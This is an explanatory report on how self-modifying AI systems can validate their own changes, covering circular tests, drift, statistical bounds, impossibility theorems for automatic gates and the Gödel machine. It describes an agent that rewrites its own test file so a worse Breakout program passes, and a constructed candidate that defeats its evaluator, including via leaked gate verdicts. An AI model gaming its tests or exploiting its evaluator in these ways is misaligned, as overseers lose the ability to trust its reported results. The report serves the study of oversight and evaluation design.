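# How a self-modifying AI system can validate its own changes without circularity

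## What it means to validate a self-modification, and when validation is circular

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to itself. It may alter its weights (the numbers that store what a neural network has learned), its code, its standing instructions, its memory, or the tests it uses to check its own work. Some of these changes help and many do harm, and validation is the process of telling them apart. For most of the history of software, programmers did this by reading the new code, running it and deciding whether to keep it. As AI systems produce more changes than people can read, validation comes to depend on programs, measurements and proofs instead. But the system that proposes a change may also have shaped the test used to judge it, in which case passing the test proves little.

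*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors at US universities gave an open model of 27 billion weights access to those weights, along with graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for writing code. The model could run itself up to twenty times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. Eight reported sessions under one protocol produced three submissions and five withdrawals. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had never seen. The newspaper found no independent replication, and the three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Still, the 6.6-point gain is informative because the model did not write the 490 problems, and the gain would be hard to interpret if it had.

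### The loop

Self-modification with validation runs in a loop. A proposer, the part of the system that suggests changes, produces a changed version called the candidate. A gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects changes, compares the candidate with the incumbent, the version now in use. The winner becomes the incumbent and makes the next proposal, so if the gate mistakenly accepts a worse version, the system both uses that version and relies on it to produce the next candidate.

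Target performance is how well the system does what people actually want it to do. The gate never measures this directly. It relies on evidence from a validation channel, which comprises everything between the candidate and the verdict: tests, data, instruments, scorers and judges. A gate works to the extent that the versions it scores higher also perform better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, says that a system improves itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, with "better" defined only relative to some evaluator.

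### An agent that edits both the program and the tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied a very simple version of the loop. A language model edits both policy.py, which plays an Atari video game, and tests.py, which scores policy.py. The following example uses invented figures and the game Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to return a ball.

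Suppose that tests.py holds ten cases. In five the ball falls straight down, and in five it bounces off a side wall first. The incumbent program handles every straight ball and three of the bounces, so it scores 8 out of 10. The agent proposes a simpler program that keeps the paddle under the ball's current position and misses every bounce. It would score 5 on the existing tests, but in the same round the agent also replaces the five bounce cases in tests.py with five more straight ones, so the candidate scores 10. A gate that compares this 10 with the incumbent's old 8 accepts the change, even though the share of balls returned in a real game would fall from 80% to 50% if half of them bounce.

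One obvious fix is to run both programs on the same tests, but the result depends on which tests are used. On the new file both programs score 10, and a gate that only blocks regressions accepts the candidate. On the old file the candidate scores 5 to the other program's 8, and the gate rejects it. So it helps to keep the tests fixed during a comparison. But the agent also wrote the old file, in an earlier round. If it had never included the bounce cases, the gate would not have rejected the candidate.

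The same result can arise more subtly, without the agent cheating or making the tests easier. Suppose the agent writes both the program and its test on the assumption that the game carries out every paddle command at once. Guo and colleagues measured real performance under conditions that the agent could not observe, including "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous command instead of carrying out the new one. A program timed for instant response will then move the paddle too late. It will still pass a test that simulates instant response, and a hundred harder tests built on the same assumption, because they all share the program's error.

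Both stories are cases of circular validation, in which the verdict depends on the proposer's own assumptions, outputs or choices, so the fault that makes a change bad can also let it pass. Neglecting bounces spoils the program and also removes the test cases that would have exposed the fault. A fixed test written by someone else can also be poor, and a circular gate will sometimes accept a good change, but the circular gate's mistakes coincide with the candidate's. Over many rounds, this produces drift, in which target performance falls even though each change passed the gate. When Guo and colleagues ran the arrangement with seven language models on five games, 15 of the 35 final programs played worse than random, though every one scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests.

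### The missing step in Good's argument

The question of who recognises an improvement is as old as the idea of self-improving machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, machines of its kind would design all the later ones. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage with the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which many retellings omit.

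Good's ultraintelligent machine is a proposer that keeps getting better. Each step in the chain also needs a working gate, because a machine that can't tell its good designs from its bad ones won't reliably improve. Judging designs is also an intellectual activity, so the machine would probably surpass people at it, but greater skill wouldn't make its judgments independent of its own assumptions. A more capable agent writes better tests for Breakout, but any false assumption it still holds about the game carries over into those tests.

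Researchers still discuss this 1965 argument, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study so far has established reliably accelerating improvement. It lists independent validation among the central constraints. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked how anyone knows what counts as "better", and observed that refining the definition may be one of the jobs people hand to each new AI.

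### Autonomy and closure

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that as a system becomes more autonomous, the burden of validation moves "from people to the system's interaction with formal and empirical constraints". A formal constraint is a rule applied mechanically, such as a rule of a game or one enforced by a proof checker or type checker. An empirical constraint is a measured outcome that the system does not decide, such as a running time, the result of an experiment or success on tasks it has never seen.

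As its title suggests, the paper also makes a much broader argument. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program able to produce the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Some researchers, including Wan and Mei, hold that training a language model approximates it, while Zenil and colleagues deny this. The dispute is about how language models predict, and the claim about validation doesn't depend on either side being right.

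The argument for the claim is that generative models have made candidates much easier to produce, but not correspondingly easier to choose among. Code, proofs, molecular structures and experimental plans now come in quantities that nobody could produce before, so choosing becomes the bottleneck. The further the search moves beyond what people can follow, the less they can help with the choosing. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London who thinks talk of AI generating ever better AI by itself is nonsense, similarly says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) that a system that really improved itself recursively would have to test the results exhaustively in the real world. None of this is a proof. Zenil and colleagues say it would count against their claim if a system learned only from its own output, with no independent evaluation or equivalent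 machinery, and still made sustained discoveries across changing fields that outsiders could verify.

The thesis depends on distinguishing autonomy from closure, which are easily confused. A system is autonomous when few people take part, and closed when its training targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same model family, with no independent signal of correctness. A robotic laboratory that plans its experiments, runs them at night and reads its own instruments may involve no people, but it is still open because the instruments provide independent evidence of whether it is right. A process can also involve a person and have almost no independent evidence, as when a reviewer approves every change after reading a summary and a score that the system itself wrote.

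The term "closed loop" causes confusion because researchers define it differently. Chen and colleagues use it for a system that generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. By that definition, a chess program that trains overnight and automatically installs the winning version is closed. Zenil and colleagues define the term by where the evidence comes from, so the same program is open by their definition, since the rules of chess determine which version won. Whether validation is circular also depends on the source of the evidence, rather than on whether a human reviews it.

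### Three kinds of loop

Zenil and colleagues divide self-improvement loops into distributional, externally evaluated and mechanism-seeking ones.

In a closed distributional loop the current model generates examples and its successor learns to reproduce them. A little mathematics shows why this leads nowhere in particular. Let Q be the probability distribution over outputs of the current model, and R that of the successor. Training minimises the average loss of R on samples from Q, which equals

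H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The term H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which training cannot change. The term D(Q‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero exactly when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore a copy. Real training uses finite samples, so the copy will be imperfect. If each generation adopts the frequencies found in N samples from the last, a standard measure of diversity shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. Sampling changes the frequencies but doesn't push them in any particular direction. A Breakout agent that learned to imitate recordings of its own play would at best play exactly as before.

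In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly everything, but a rule set, an environment, a verifier or a measurement determines what is selected. For the Breakout agent, the external measurement could be the score from real games that somebody else set up.

In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system goes further. It states an explicit hypothesis about how something works, derives consequences that were not already in its data, and uses observation or formal checking to decide between rival hypotheses. The Breakout agent might hypothesize that the game repeats the previous command on a quarter of all frames, calculate how late the paddle would arrive, and run the game to check. Such a loop could uncover the sticky actions, which neither policy.py nor tests.py accounted for.

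Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the difference. They took 48 hidden rules that each generate a string of bits, and gave a learner the first eight bits and 14 rounds to add evidence. In the closed version, the learner accepted bits generated by its current best rule. In a second version, it received the true value at a random position each round. In a third, it chose the position where its leading hypotheses were most divided and received the true value there. Accuracy on a 64-bit continuation was 0.538 for the closed loop, 0.990 with random outside evidence and 1.000 with chosen outside evidence. In all three versions, the learner's rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so a gate that checked internal agreement could not have distinguished them.

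This is a toy experiment with an unsurprising result, and its useful part is the perfect agreement in the failing loop. The hidden rules came from a known collection of 11,250, which makes the search far easier than most real ones. The outside source also supplied parts of the true answer, whereas a gate would only have accepted or rejected a proposal. The experiment therefore shows that outside evidence is valuable but provides little information about how good a gate has to be.

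### Why self-play, proof checking and timed code are not circular

A chess program that learns by self-play generates all of its training games and may never see a human one. But the rules of chess determine which moves are legal and which positions are checkmate, and nothing the program produces can change them. When a new version plays the old one, those rules determine the result, however highly the new version rated its own moves.

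Similarly, a model may invent both a mathematical conjecture and its proof, and a proof checker then tests every step against fixed rules of inference, regardless of the model's confidence. If the specification (the exact statement of what the proof is supposed to show) is wrong, a valid proof can still establish something other than what people wanted, but that fault is separate from circularity.

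When a model rewrites a program, a clock can measure whether the new version is faster. Speed alone doesn't validate the change, because a program can run faster by skipping work it is supposed to do. Zenil and colleagues therefore refer to a trusted benchmark, meaning that somebody other than the model fixes the inputs and checks that the outputs are still correct.

These loops avoid circularity because each has a trusted core, a small part of the validation channel that everyone takes as correct and that the change being judged cannot alter. The trusted core is the rules engine in chess, the checker in mathematics, and the clock and benchmark in timed code. If the chess program had write access to the rules engine, its loop would become circular. Systems with very broad aims face a harder problem, because their evaluators may also need to improve.

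The share of human-written material is thus a bad measure of closure, since it can be near zero in all three examples. Even when the outside signal does arrive as training data, its share in any one round is not very informative. Zenil and colleagues analyze a simple model in which each new version mixes some data from a fixed outside source with the current version's output. The error that remains in this model depends on the correction accumulated over all rounds. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the original error left after t rounds is 1/(t+1), which goes to zero even though the outside share does too. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error is never removed.

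### Four questions for finding circularity

Four questions reveal most cases of circularity: who writes the test, who can read it, who chooses the cases, and whether the test and the candidate share a source of error. These questions largely follow Guo and colleagues' conditions for a trustworthy audit and their warning about tests that share the program's mistaken assumptions.

| | Who writes the test | Who can read it | Who chooses the cases | Shared source of error |
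|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout agent with its own tests | The agent | The agent | The agent | Yes: both files rest on the same assumptions |
| Chess self-play | People, who fixed the rules | Everyone | The system, by generating its own opponents | None about who won; possible about which opponents matter |
| Proof checking | The authors of the checker | Everyone | Nobody: a proof covers the whole statement | Only if the system also wrote the specification |
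| Timed code | The owner of the benchmark | Varies | The owner of the benchmark | Little, unless the system also checks the outputs |

The easiest thing to establish is who wrote the test, and if the proposer did, the other safeguards usually fail too. The proposer can safely read a test that covers everything required, as the rules of chess do. But a benchmark of fifty inputs stands in for thousands of others, and a proposer that knows the fifty can tune a program to them and neglect the rest. A test that is only a sample should therefore be sealed, meaning that the proposer can neither write nor read it and never sees its detailed scores. An agent that learns by how much it failed each round can gradually fit its changes to a test it has never read. Guo and colleagues therefore return only a single bit, accept or reject.

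The choice of test cases needs a separate check, because a system can leave the scoring rule alone and still pick what the rule applies to. The Breakout agent did this when it swapped bounces for straight balls. Self-play is partly vulnerable to the same problem. The rules of the game determine who wins, but the system supplies the opponents, so it can become very good at beating versions of itself while staying weak against a style it never generates.

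Shared error is the hardest to rule out. A second language model used as a judge may not be independent, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Zenil and colleagues found weak evidence of this in 26 versions of language models from five families. They fitted each model's predictions with a common class of simple rules, and what the rules left unexplained was more alike within a family (a correlation of 0.47) than across families (0.29). The evidence is weak because they chose that comparison after running another one, and they warn that the fitting method may account for part of the resemblance. Shared error would be a concern even without this result. File permissions and access logs will usually answer the questions about writing, reading and choosing, but a shared mistake leaves no trace in either the program or the test. It shows only when something outside both, such as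 a real game with sticky actions, gives a different result.

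## Mathematical limits on automatic gates

An automatic gate is a program that accepts or rejects changes without consulting anybody. The gates in the Breakout example failed because of how they were set up, but several mathematical results limit how many bad changes even a more careful program with more computing time could catch. Some concern what the loop trains on or what evidence reaches the gate, and others concern how much one program can determine about another. All of them depend on assumptions, a few of which are far from ordinary practice.

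### Training a model to match itself

The best possible successor in a closed distributional loop is, as before, an exact copy of the current model. A small example shows what happens if the training loss also serves as the gate. A model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. A candidate answers it correctly 90% of the time. The gate samples answers from the current model and calculates each version's average loss on them, in bits:

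- current model: −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97
- candidate: −0.6 log₂ 0.9 − 0.4 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.42

The gate keeps the model with the lower loss, so it rejects the better candidate, which is right 90% of the time. That candidate has a higher loss because it gives little probability to a mistake that the current model often makes. The gate also rejects a candidate that is right only 30% of the time, but ranks it above the better one because its loss is lower, at about 1.25. The loss measures how closely a candidate resembles the current model, regardless of whether a change makes it better or worse.

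Zenil and colleagues derive this result for a model that can represent any distribution and learns from unlimited samples. They also assume that nothing else affects the training data. If a filter discards some outputs before training, the ideal successor matches the filtered mixture instead. For example, a filter that keeps every correct answer and discards half of the wrong ones changes the ratio of right to wrong from 60:40 to 60:20, so the ideal successor is right 75% of the time. But the filter needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which the training loss does not provide.

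The model can also act as its own filter. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) observe that language models are often better at checking answers than producing them. They analyse "sharpening", training that uses the model as its own verifier to shift it towards high-quality answers. They accept that sharpening cannot create information the model lacked, but it can make good answers more likely if the model could already produce them.

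A crude way to do this is to train on the majority answer out of three attempts. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, and further rounds push that figure towards 100%. If it starts at 40%, the majority is right only about 35% of the time, and further rounds push the figure towards zero. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which rewards answers through either internal agreement or external checks, reports gains in arithmetic, algebra and coding without labelled data. It also warns that models with no external grounding can reinforce their own errors. The identity covers only pure imitation, so it does not rule out a model learning something useful by selecting among its own outputs.

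### How much outside data the loop needs

Outside data can also give the loop a direction. In symbols, the simple mixing model of Zenil and colleagues is:

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ

Here P is a fixed distribution from outside, Qₜ is the current model's distribution, and aₜ is the weight on the outside data in round t. Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error, Qₜ − P, by 1 − aₜ. After t rounds the fraction left is the product

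(1 − a₀)(1 − a₁)…(1 − aₜ₋₁).

This product explains why the two schedules from the previous section end so differently. With weights of 1/(t + 2), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each denominator cancels against the next numerator, so 1% of the initial error remains after 99 rounds. With weights of 1/(t + 2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product after t rounds is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). After 99 rounds, 50.5% of the initial error remains, and this share tends to one half as the rounds continue.

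If a model starts out right 60% of the time and the outside data are always right, the first schedule brings it to 99.6% correct answers after 99 rounds. The second brings it to 79.8% and can never exceed 80%. The sum of the weights grows without limit in the first schedule but never exceeds about 0.65 in the second. As long as no single weight equals 1, the initial error disappears if and only if the sum of the weights is infinite.

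Wen summarises an argument of Zenil's as requiring either symbolic model synthesis or an external signal that does not vanish. Zenil and colleagues correct this claim in their newer paper, where they say that requiring a minimum share of outside data in every generation is too strong.

Finite samples add noise in every round, but Zenil and colleagues show that the error still goes to zero if the number of samples multiplied by the outside weight grows without limit. For the first schedule, (t + 2)² samples are enough, or 10,000 in the round where the outside weight is 1/100. In the model, P is also fixed and correct. If the outside data contain a systematic mistake, the system moves steadily closer to that mistake by the same arithmetic.

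### Evidence that barely separates good changes from bad

A gate with a sensible objective can still fail if its evidence looks much the same for good and bad changes. Guo and colleagues state this as a bound on any gate that uses only what the agent can see, such as its code, its tests and their results. Let P₊ be the distribution of that evidence when a candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and P₋ the distribution when it is worse. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₊, P₋), is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when the evidence separates the two cases perfectly.

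The bound follows in a few lines. "The gate accepts" is an event that depends on the evidence, so the gate's chance of accepting a good candidate can exceed its chance of accepting a bad one by at most TV(P₊, P₋). The rate of false rejections is 1 minus the first chance, and the rate of false acceptances is the second. Therefore

false rejections + false acceptances ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

Suppose a gate's only evidence is whether a candidate passes the agent's own tests. If 60% of good candidates and 40% of bad ones pass, the total variation distance between the two groups' results is 0.2. The rates of rejecting good candidates and accepting bad ones must then add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Accepting exactly the candidates that pass makes both rates 0.4.

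Now suppose 90% of good candidates and 70% of bad ones pass. The distance is still 0.2, but a gate that accepts every candidate that passes now rejects only 10% of the good ones and accepts 70% of the bad ones. If half of all proposals are bad, about 44% of the changes it accepts make the program worse. Both gates satisfy the bound because, as *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) explains, arguments from total variation restrict only the sum of the two errors, so someone still has to decide which error matters more.

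This bound is textbook statistics. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connect it to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about the best way to choose between two hypotheses. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting classifiers' mistakes, proves that the best possible test attains the bound exactly. This report uses the bound to separate two ways of improving a gate: making better use of the evidence and getting better evidence.

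Better use of the evidence can bring a gate closer to the bound but never past it. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) restates the rule that processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the total variation distance between them. An agent that rereads its test results, summarises them or argues with itself about them is only processing what it already has, though this can still be useful. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list with a single 1 hidden among zeros. If the list has eight places, the position of the 1 carries three bits of information, and a learner who checks four places gains two bits on average. Checking all eight gains the third bit, after which further study reveals nothing more.

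Better evidence changes the bound itself. If 95% of good candidates but only 15% of bad ones pass a trial in a real game, the distance is at least 0.8, and a gate that uses the trial can limit its errors to rejecting 5% of good candidates and accepting 15% of bad ones. An outside source helps only if it separates good changes from bad ones. Guo and colleagues stress that their limit is conditional and does not show that an agent's own evidence is always uninformative. If the agent's tests passed 99% of good changes and 1% of bad ones, the bound would hardly matter. Measuring how far apart the distributions are in a given system requires experiments.

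Even at a low error rate, errors can add up over many rounds. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, Scrivens (2026) limits the sum of a gate's false-acceptance rates over all rounds and asks how many safe changes the gate can still accept. In one calculation, the rates may add up to 1 over a million rounds, which allows a rate of one in a million per round. If safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on the gate's measurement, the best gate accepts about 87 safe changes in total. A gate that accepts only changes it has proved safe accepts about 500,000 if it can prove half of the safe changes safe.

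The contrast depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. With a separation of five standard deviations, the same formula gives the ordinary gate about 600,000 acceptances. Scrivens also proves that useful acceptances eventually stop if the permitted error rate falls fast enough, for example as 1/n² in round n. The proof does not cover some slower schedules whose sums are still finite, and it assumes that the distributions for safe and unsafe changes keep overlapping. A gate that collects more evidence about each candidate could reduce the overlap, so the calculation is mainly a reason not to run a mediocre test a million times.

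### The candidate that does the opposite

A candidate's complete code determines what it will do, so a gate that has the code has all the evidence it could need. In principle, good and bad changes are then perfectly distinguishable, so the total variation bound allows a gate with no errors. But the gate must still work out from the code how the program will behave, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no gate can do this for every program.

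The incumbent and the candidate are modeled as computer programs that may run for any length of time. The gate is also a program, which takes the code of both, always halts, and answers "accept" or "reject". It is sound if it accepts only true improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. The true score can be very simple. For example, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise.

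To see why no gate can be both sound and complete, take an incumbent that prints 0 and therefore scores 0. Then write a candidate, q, that works as follows:

1. Run a copy of the gate on the incumbent and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, print 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, print 1.

| Gate's verdict on q | What q prints | True score of q | The gate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, the same as the incumbent | It accepted a change that is no improvement |
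| Reject | 1 | 1, better than the incumbent | It rejected a true improvement |

The candidate is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, so either verdict is wrong. The first step requires q to contain a description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such programs exist.

The gate cannot avoid this problem by running q and checking its output. Running q would start the copy of the gate inside it, which would run q again, and so on forever. A gate that always halts must stop the simulation at some point and answer, and q then does the opposite.

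The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Printing 0 or 1 is just a convenient example. If the score were average points in Breakout, the candidate would track the ball if the gate rejected it and leave the paddle still if the gate accepted it.

Moser and colleagues then consider an apparently easier job. A search program has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, rather than judge every candidate, and it may read the code that generates the list. This fails for a similar reason. The generator can put a version of q first and fill the rest of the list with copies of the incumbent. This version of q runs the search program and prints 0 if the search picks it, or 1 if it does not. If the search picks it, it is not an improvement. If the search does not pick it, it is the only improvement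 on the list, and the search has missed it.

Moser and colleagues concede that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Rice showed that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given property of behaviour, unless every program has it or none does. Once the incumbent is fixed, "scores higher than the incumbent" is a property of this kind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) had already cited Rice's theorem as an obstacle to a general test of improvement, crediting the point to a 2012 work by Wiedermann. Moser and colleagues add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and the result about search. They also wrote out their three main theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, which makes a slip in the logic unlikely but doesn't show that the assumptions fit a real system.

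The guarantees are impossible only in combination. A gate can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change. A gate that requires a proof of improvement can be sound and still accept useful changes, but for the simple score above it will always fail to accept infinitely many true improvements.

### Coins, secrets and extra reviewers

Since q depends on knowing the verdict, an obvious countermeasure is to make the gate unpredictable with coin tosses. These can hide a particular verdict from the proposer, but they do not let a program decide questions that were previously undecidable. Suppose a gate tosses three coins and, for every pair of programs, gives the right answer with a probability of at least two-thirds. An ordinary program can run the gate on all eight possible sequences of tosses and take the majority verdict. At least six of the eight runs must be right,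 so the majority is always right, and this ordinary program would be the perfect gate that cannot exist. The same argument works for any such gate that halts on every sequence of tosses.

By the theorem, every gate has a candidate q that defeats it, even if the gate's code is secret. Writing q requires that code, so secrecy may stop the proposer from writing it, but q still exists and a guarantee covering all candidates is still false. Moser and colleagues conclude that secrecy protects against a particular attacker without repairing the guarantee. They add that the protection wears off if the proposer can query the gate, watch its verdicts or read leaked transcripts, because the proposer can then learn to predict the gate.

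Someone running a real system may need protection against the actual proposer much more than a guarantee about every conceivable program. The theorem therefore doesn't count against using sealed tests, though the warning about leaks is a reason to seal them well.

Giving the gate memory does not remove this limit. At any given moment, the gate and the contents of its memory form a fixed program, and some candidate defeats it. Dividing the work among several AI agents, such as one that proposes, one that reviews and one that runs the tests, does not help either. A single program can simulate all the agents and the messages between them, so the theorem also applies to the group.

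### Gates that consult people

The proof needs q to run a copy of the gate. If the gate asks a person, there is no complete program to copy, so the theorem does not apply. Computer scientists often model this situation with an oracle, a black box that a program can query but not look inside. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses an oracle with random yes-or-no answers to represent human judgement. The same device also represents search results and sensor observations, so the exemption extends to a gate that waits for a laboratory measurement, which a candidate cannot compute from the gate's code.

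Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole". Their theorem limits what full automation can guarantee, but it does not cover how well people do the job. A human reviewer can be careless or predictable. If q could submit the same question to the same reviewer and rely on getting the same answer, it could again do the opposite.

The total variation bound, however, does apply to people. Its proof does not involve computation, so it covers anyone who decides from given evidence. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary and test score cannot have a lower total error than the best program with the same summary and score. A person improves the gate by bringing knowledge that was missing from the file or by examining something else.

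### A time limit, and what it hides

In practice, tests have time limits. Moser and colleagues define a timed score that counts a success only if the program finishes within T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A gate can then run every proposal up to the limit and return the first with a higher timed score than the incumbent. This procedure always halts, and it returns only changes that raise the timed score. If all the proposals arrive on time and at least one raises the score, the procedure will find one that does.

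The candidate q is now harmless. To finish in time, it would have to run the gate, which would run q, so q would have to complete a full run of itself with steps left over. It therefore runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. The limits may depend on the programs under test, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* avoids Rice's theorem in a similar way, by judging only the behaviour that appears within a bounded simulation.

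The guarantee extends to agents that interact with an environment, provided that there are finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a time limit on each step, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The gate then calculates the average reward over every possible history. Even with only two possible observations per step, thirty steps allow more than a billion histories, so for most real tasks the guarantee is only theoretical. A practical gate would have to sample histories, which reintroduces statistical error.

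A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the timed score while lowering the true one. With four tasks, the series has three programs. "Fast" means the program solves a task within the time limit, and "slow" means it solves the task after the limit.

| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Measured score | True score |
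|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| After the first change | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fails | 1 | 3 |
| After the second change | Fast | Fast | Fails | Fails | 2 | 2 |

The original program solves every task, but too slowly for the test, so its measured score is 0. The first change speeds up one task and breaks the fourth. The gate counts the gain but not the loss, because the program was already too slow to pass the fourth task. The second change has the same effect. With 100 tasks, fifty accepted changes like these would raise the measured score from 0 to 50 while lowering the true score from 100 to 50.

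The proposer in this example did not write the test, does not alter it and need not know anything about it, so this drift can occur without any circularity in the validation. It requires only that the test leave the same things unmeasured from round to round, and that a series of changes make some of those things worse to improve things it does measure.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the four-task example, a long enough limit gives the three programs scores of 4, 3 and 2, which exposes the decline immediately. Undoing the damage also requires a saved copy of the original program. Any longer limit still leaves room for even slower programs. The researchers say it is an open question how quickly drift can build up when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

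The example also assumes that a slow answer is as useful as a fast one. For a program that has to return a ball before it passes the paddle, a late answer is useless, so the timed score is much closer to what people want. Whether the series counts as drift depends on the program's purpose, so the gate cannot detect it from the scores.

### What the theorems do not show about ordinary systems

The impossibility theorems are worst-case results. They show that every gate fails on at least one candidate, but not how often such candidates occur. A gate could fail on q and still be right about every change that a particular system proposes. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted settings.

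For any finite list of candidate changes, a perfect gate exists in the form of a table that gives the correct verdict on each change. A system that proposes ten thousand changes in its lifetime needs only ten thousand entries. No theorem about computability forbids such a table, but finding the correct verdicts to put in it remains an obstacle.

Designers can also restrict what candidates can do. If an agent may change only the numerical settings of a Breakout controller that always finishes in a fixed number of steps, it cannot write a candidate that runs the gate. This restriction excludes some improvements, perhaps including the best ones, but most ordinary software changes don't need to run the gate.

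Moser and colleagues describe q as the formal counterpart of a system that exploits its evaluator. The resemblance is loose, because such a system gets a high score for poor work and gains nothing from being good whenever the evaluator rejects it. The four-task example is closer to the failures one would expect in practice, since it needs only an incomplete test and a series of plausible changes.

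For ordinary systems, the total variation bound is therefore probably the more useful guide, because it concerns the changes that a proposer actually makes. But the bound depends on how well the evidence separates good changes from bad, and estimating that requires a sample of changes whose true effects are already known. If the gate's past verdicts are the only record of those effects, the estimate will repeat the gate's mistakes.

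## Proof as the test a change must pass

A gate that judges changes from samples of their behaviour can only be as good as the samples. A proof gate instead requires the proposer to submit a proof that the candidate is better than the incumbent. The gate then runs a proof checker, which confirms that every line of the proof either is an axiom (a statement it accepts without proof) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. If the proof is missing or contains a bad step, the gate rejects the candidate.

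This moves the hard work to the proposer. The gate doesn't have to work out for itself what a candidate will do. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, because a false proof will fail at some line even if the proposer is hostile.

Suppose the Breakout program predicts where the ball will land by following its flight frame by frame, and the agent proposes a formula that calculates the landing point directly. A proof that the two methods agree for every position and angle covers every bounce, including those missing from the test files. But the proof rests on axioms about how the ball moves, and it guarantees nothing if one of them is false in the real game.

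### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with some ordinary method for dealing with its environment, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms that describe:

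- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
- which inputs count as rewards, and what each operation costs
- what the designers know about the environment
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability
- the program's own initial code
- the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, such as expected reward over the rest of its life

The program, like the candidate q, contains a full description of itself. Writing such a program is no harder than writing one that prints its own text.

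The searcher runs many small programs that each try to build a proof. They can add lines only through a few fixed instructions, such as copying in an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so every line is valid. Another instruction turns an observation into a theorem. If the machine reads certain bits of its memory at a certain time, the program can add a line stating what their values were, so a proof about a change can use outside evidence.

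The machine runs a rewrite only after it has proved a "target theorem", the claim that switching to the new code at a given time yields higher utility than continuing with the present code. Continuing includes searching for other rewrites, so the machine compares each rewrite with everything it might find later.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. If left alone, after 10 hours it will find a rewrite that raises its earnings to 12 points an hour, for a total of 11,980. Rewrite A earns 11 points an hour immediately but deletes the proof searcher, so the machine earns 11,000 in total. Rewrite B also earns 11 points an hour but keeps the searcher, so the machine still finds the 12-point rewrite after 10 hours and earns 11,990 in total. The target theorem is false for A and true for B, although both would raise earnings in the first hour.

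Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another. The result is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, and assumes the axioms are consistent. The machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

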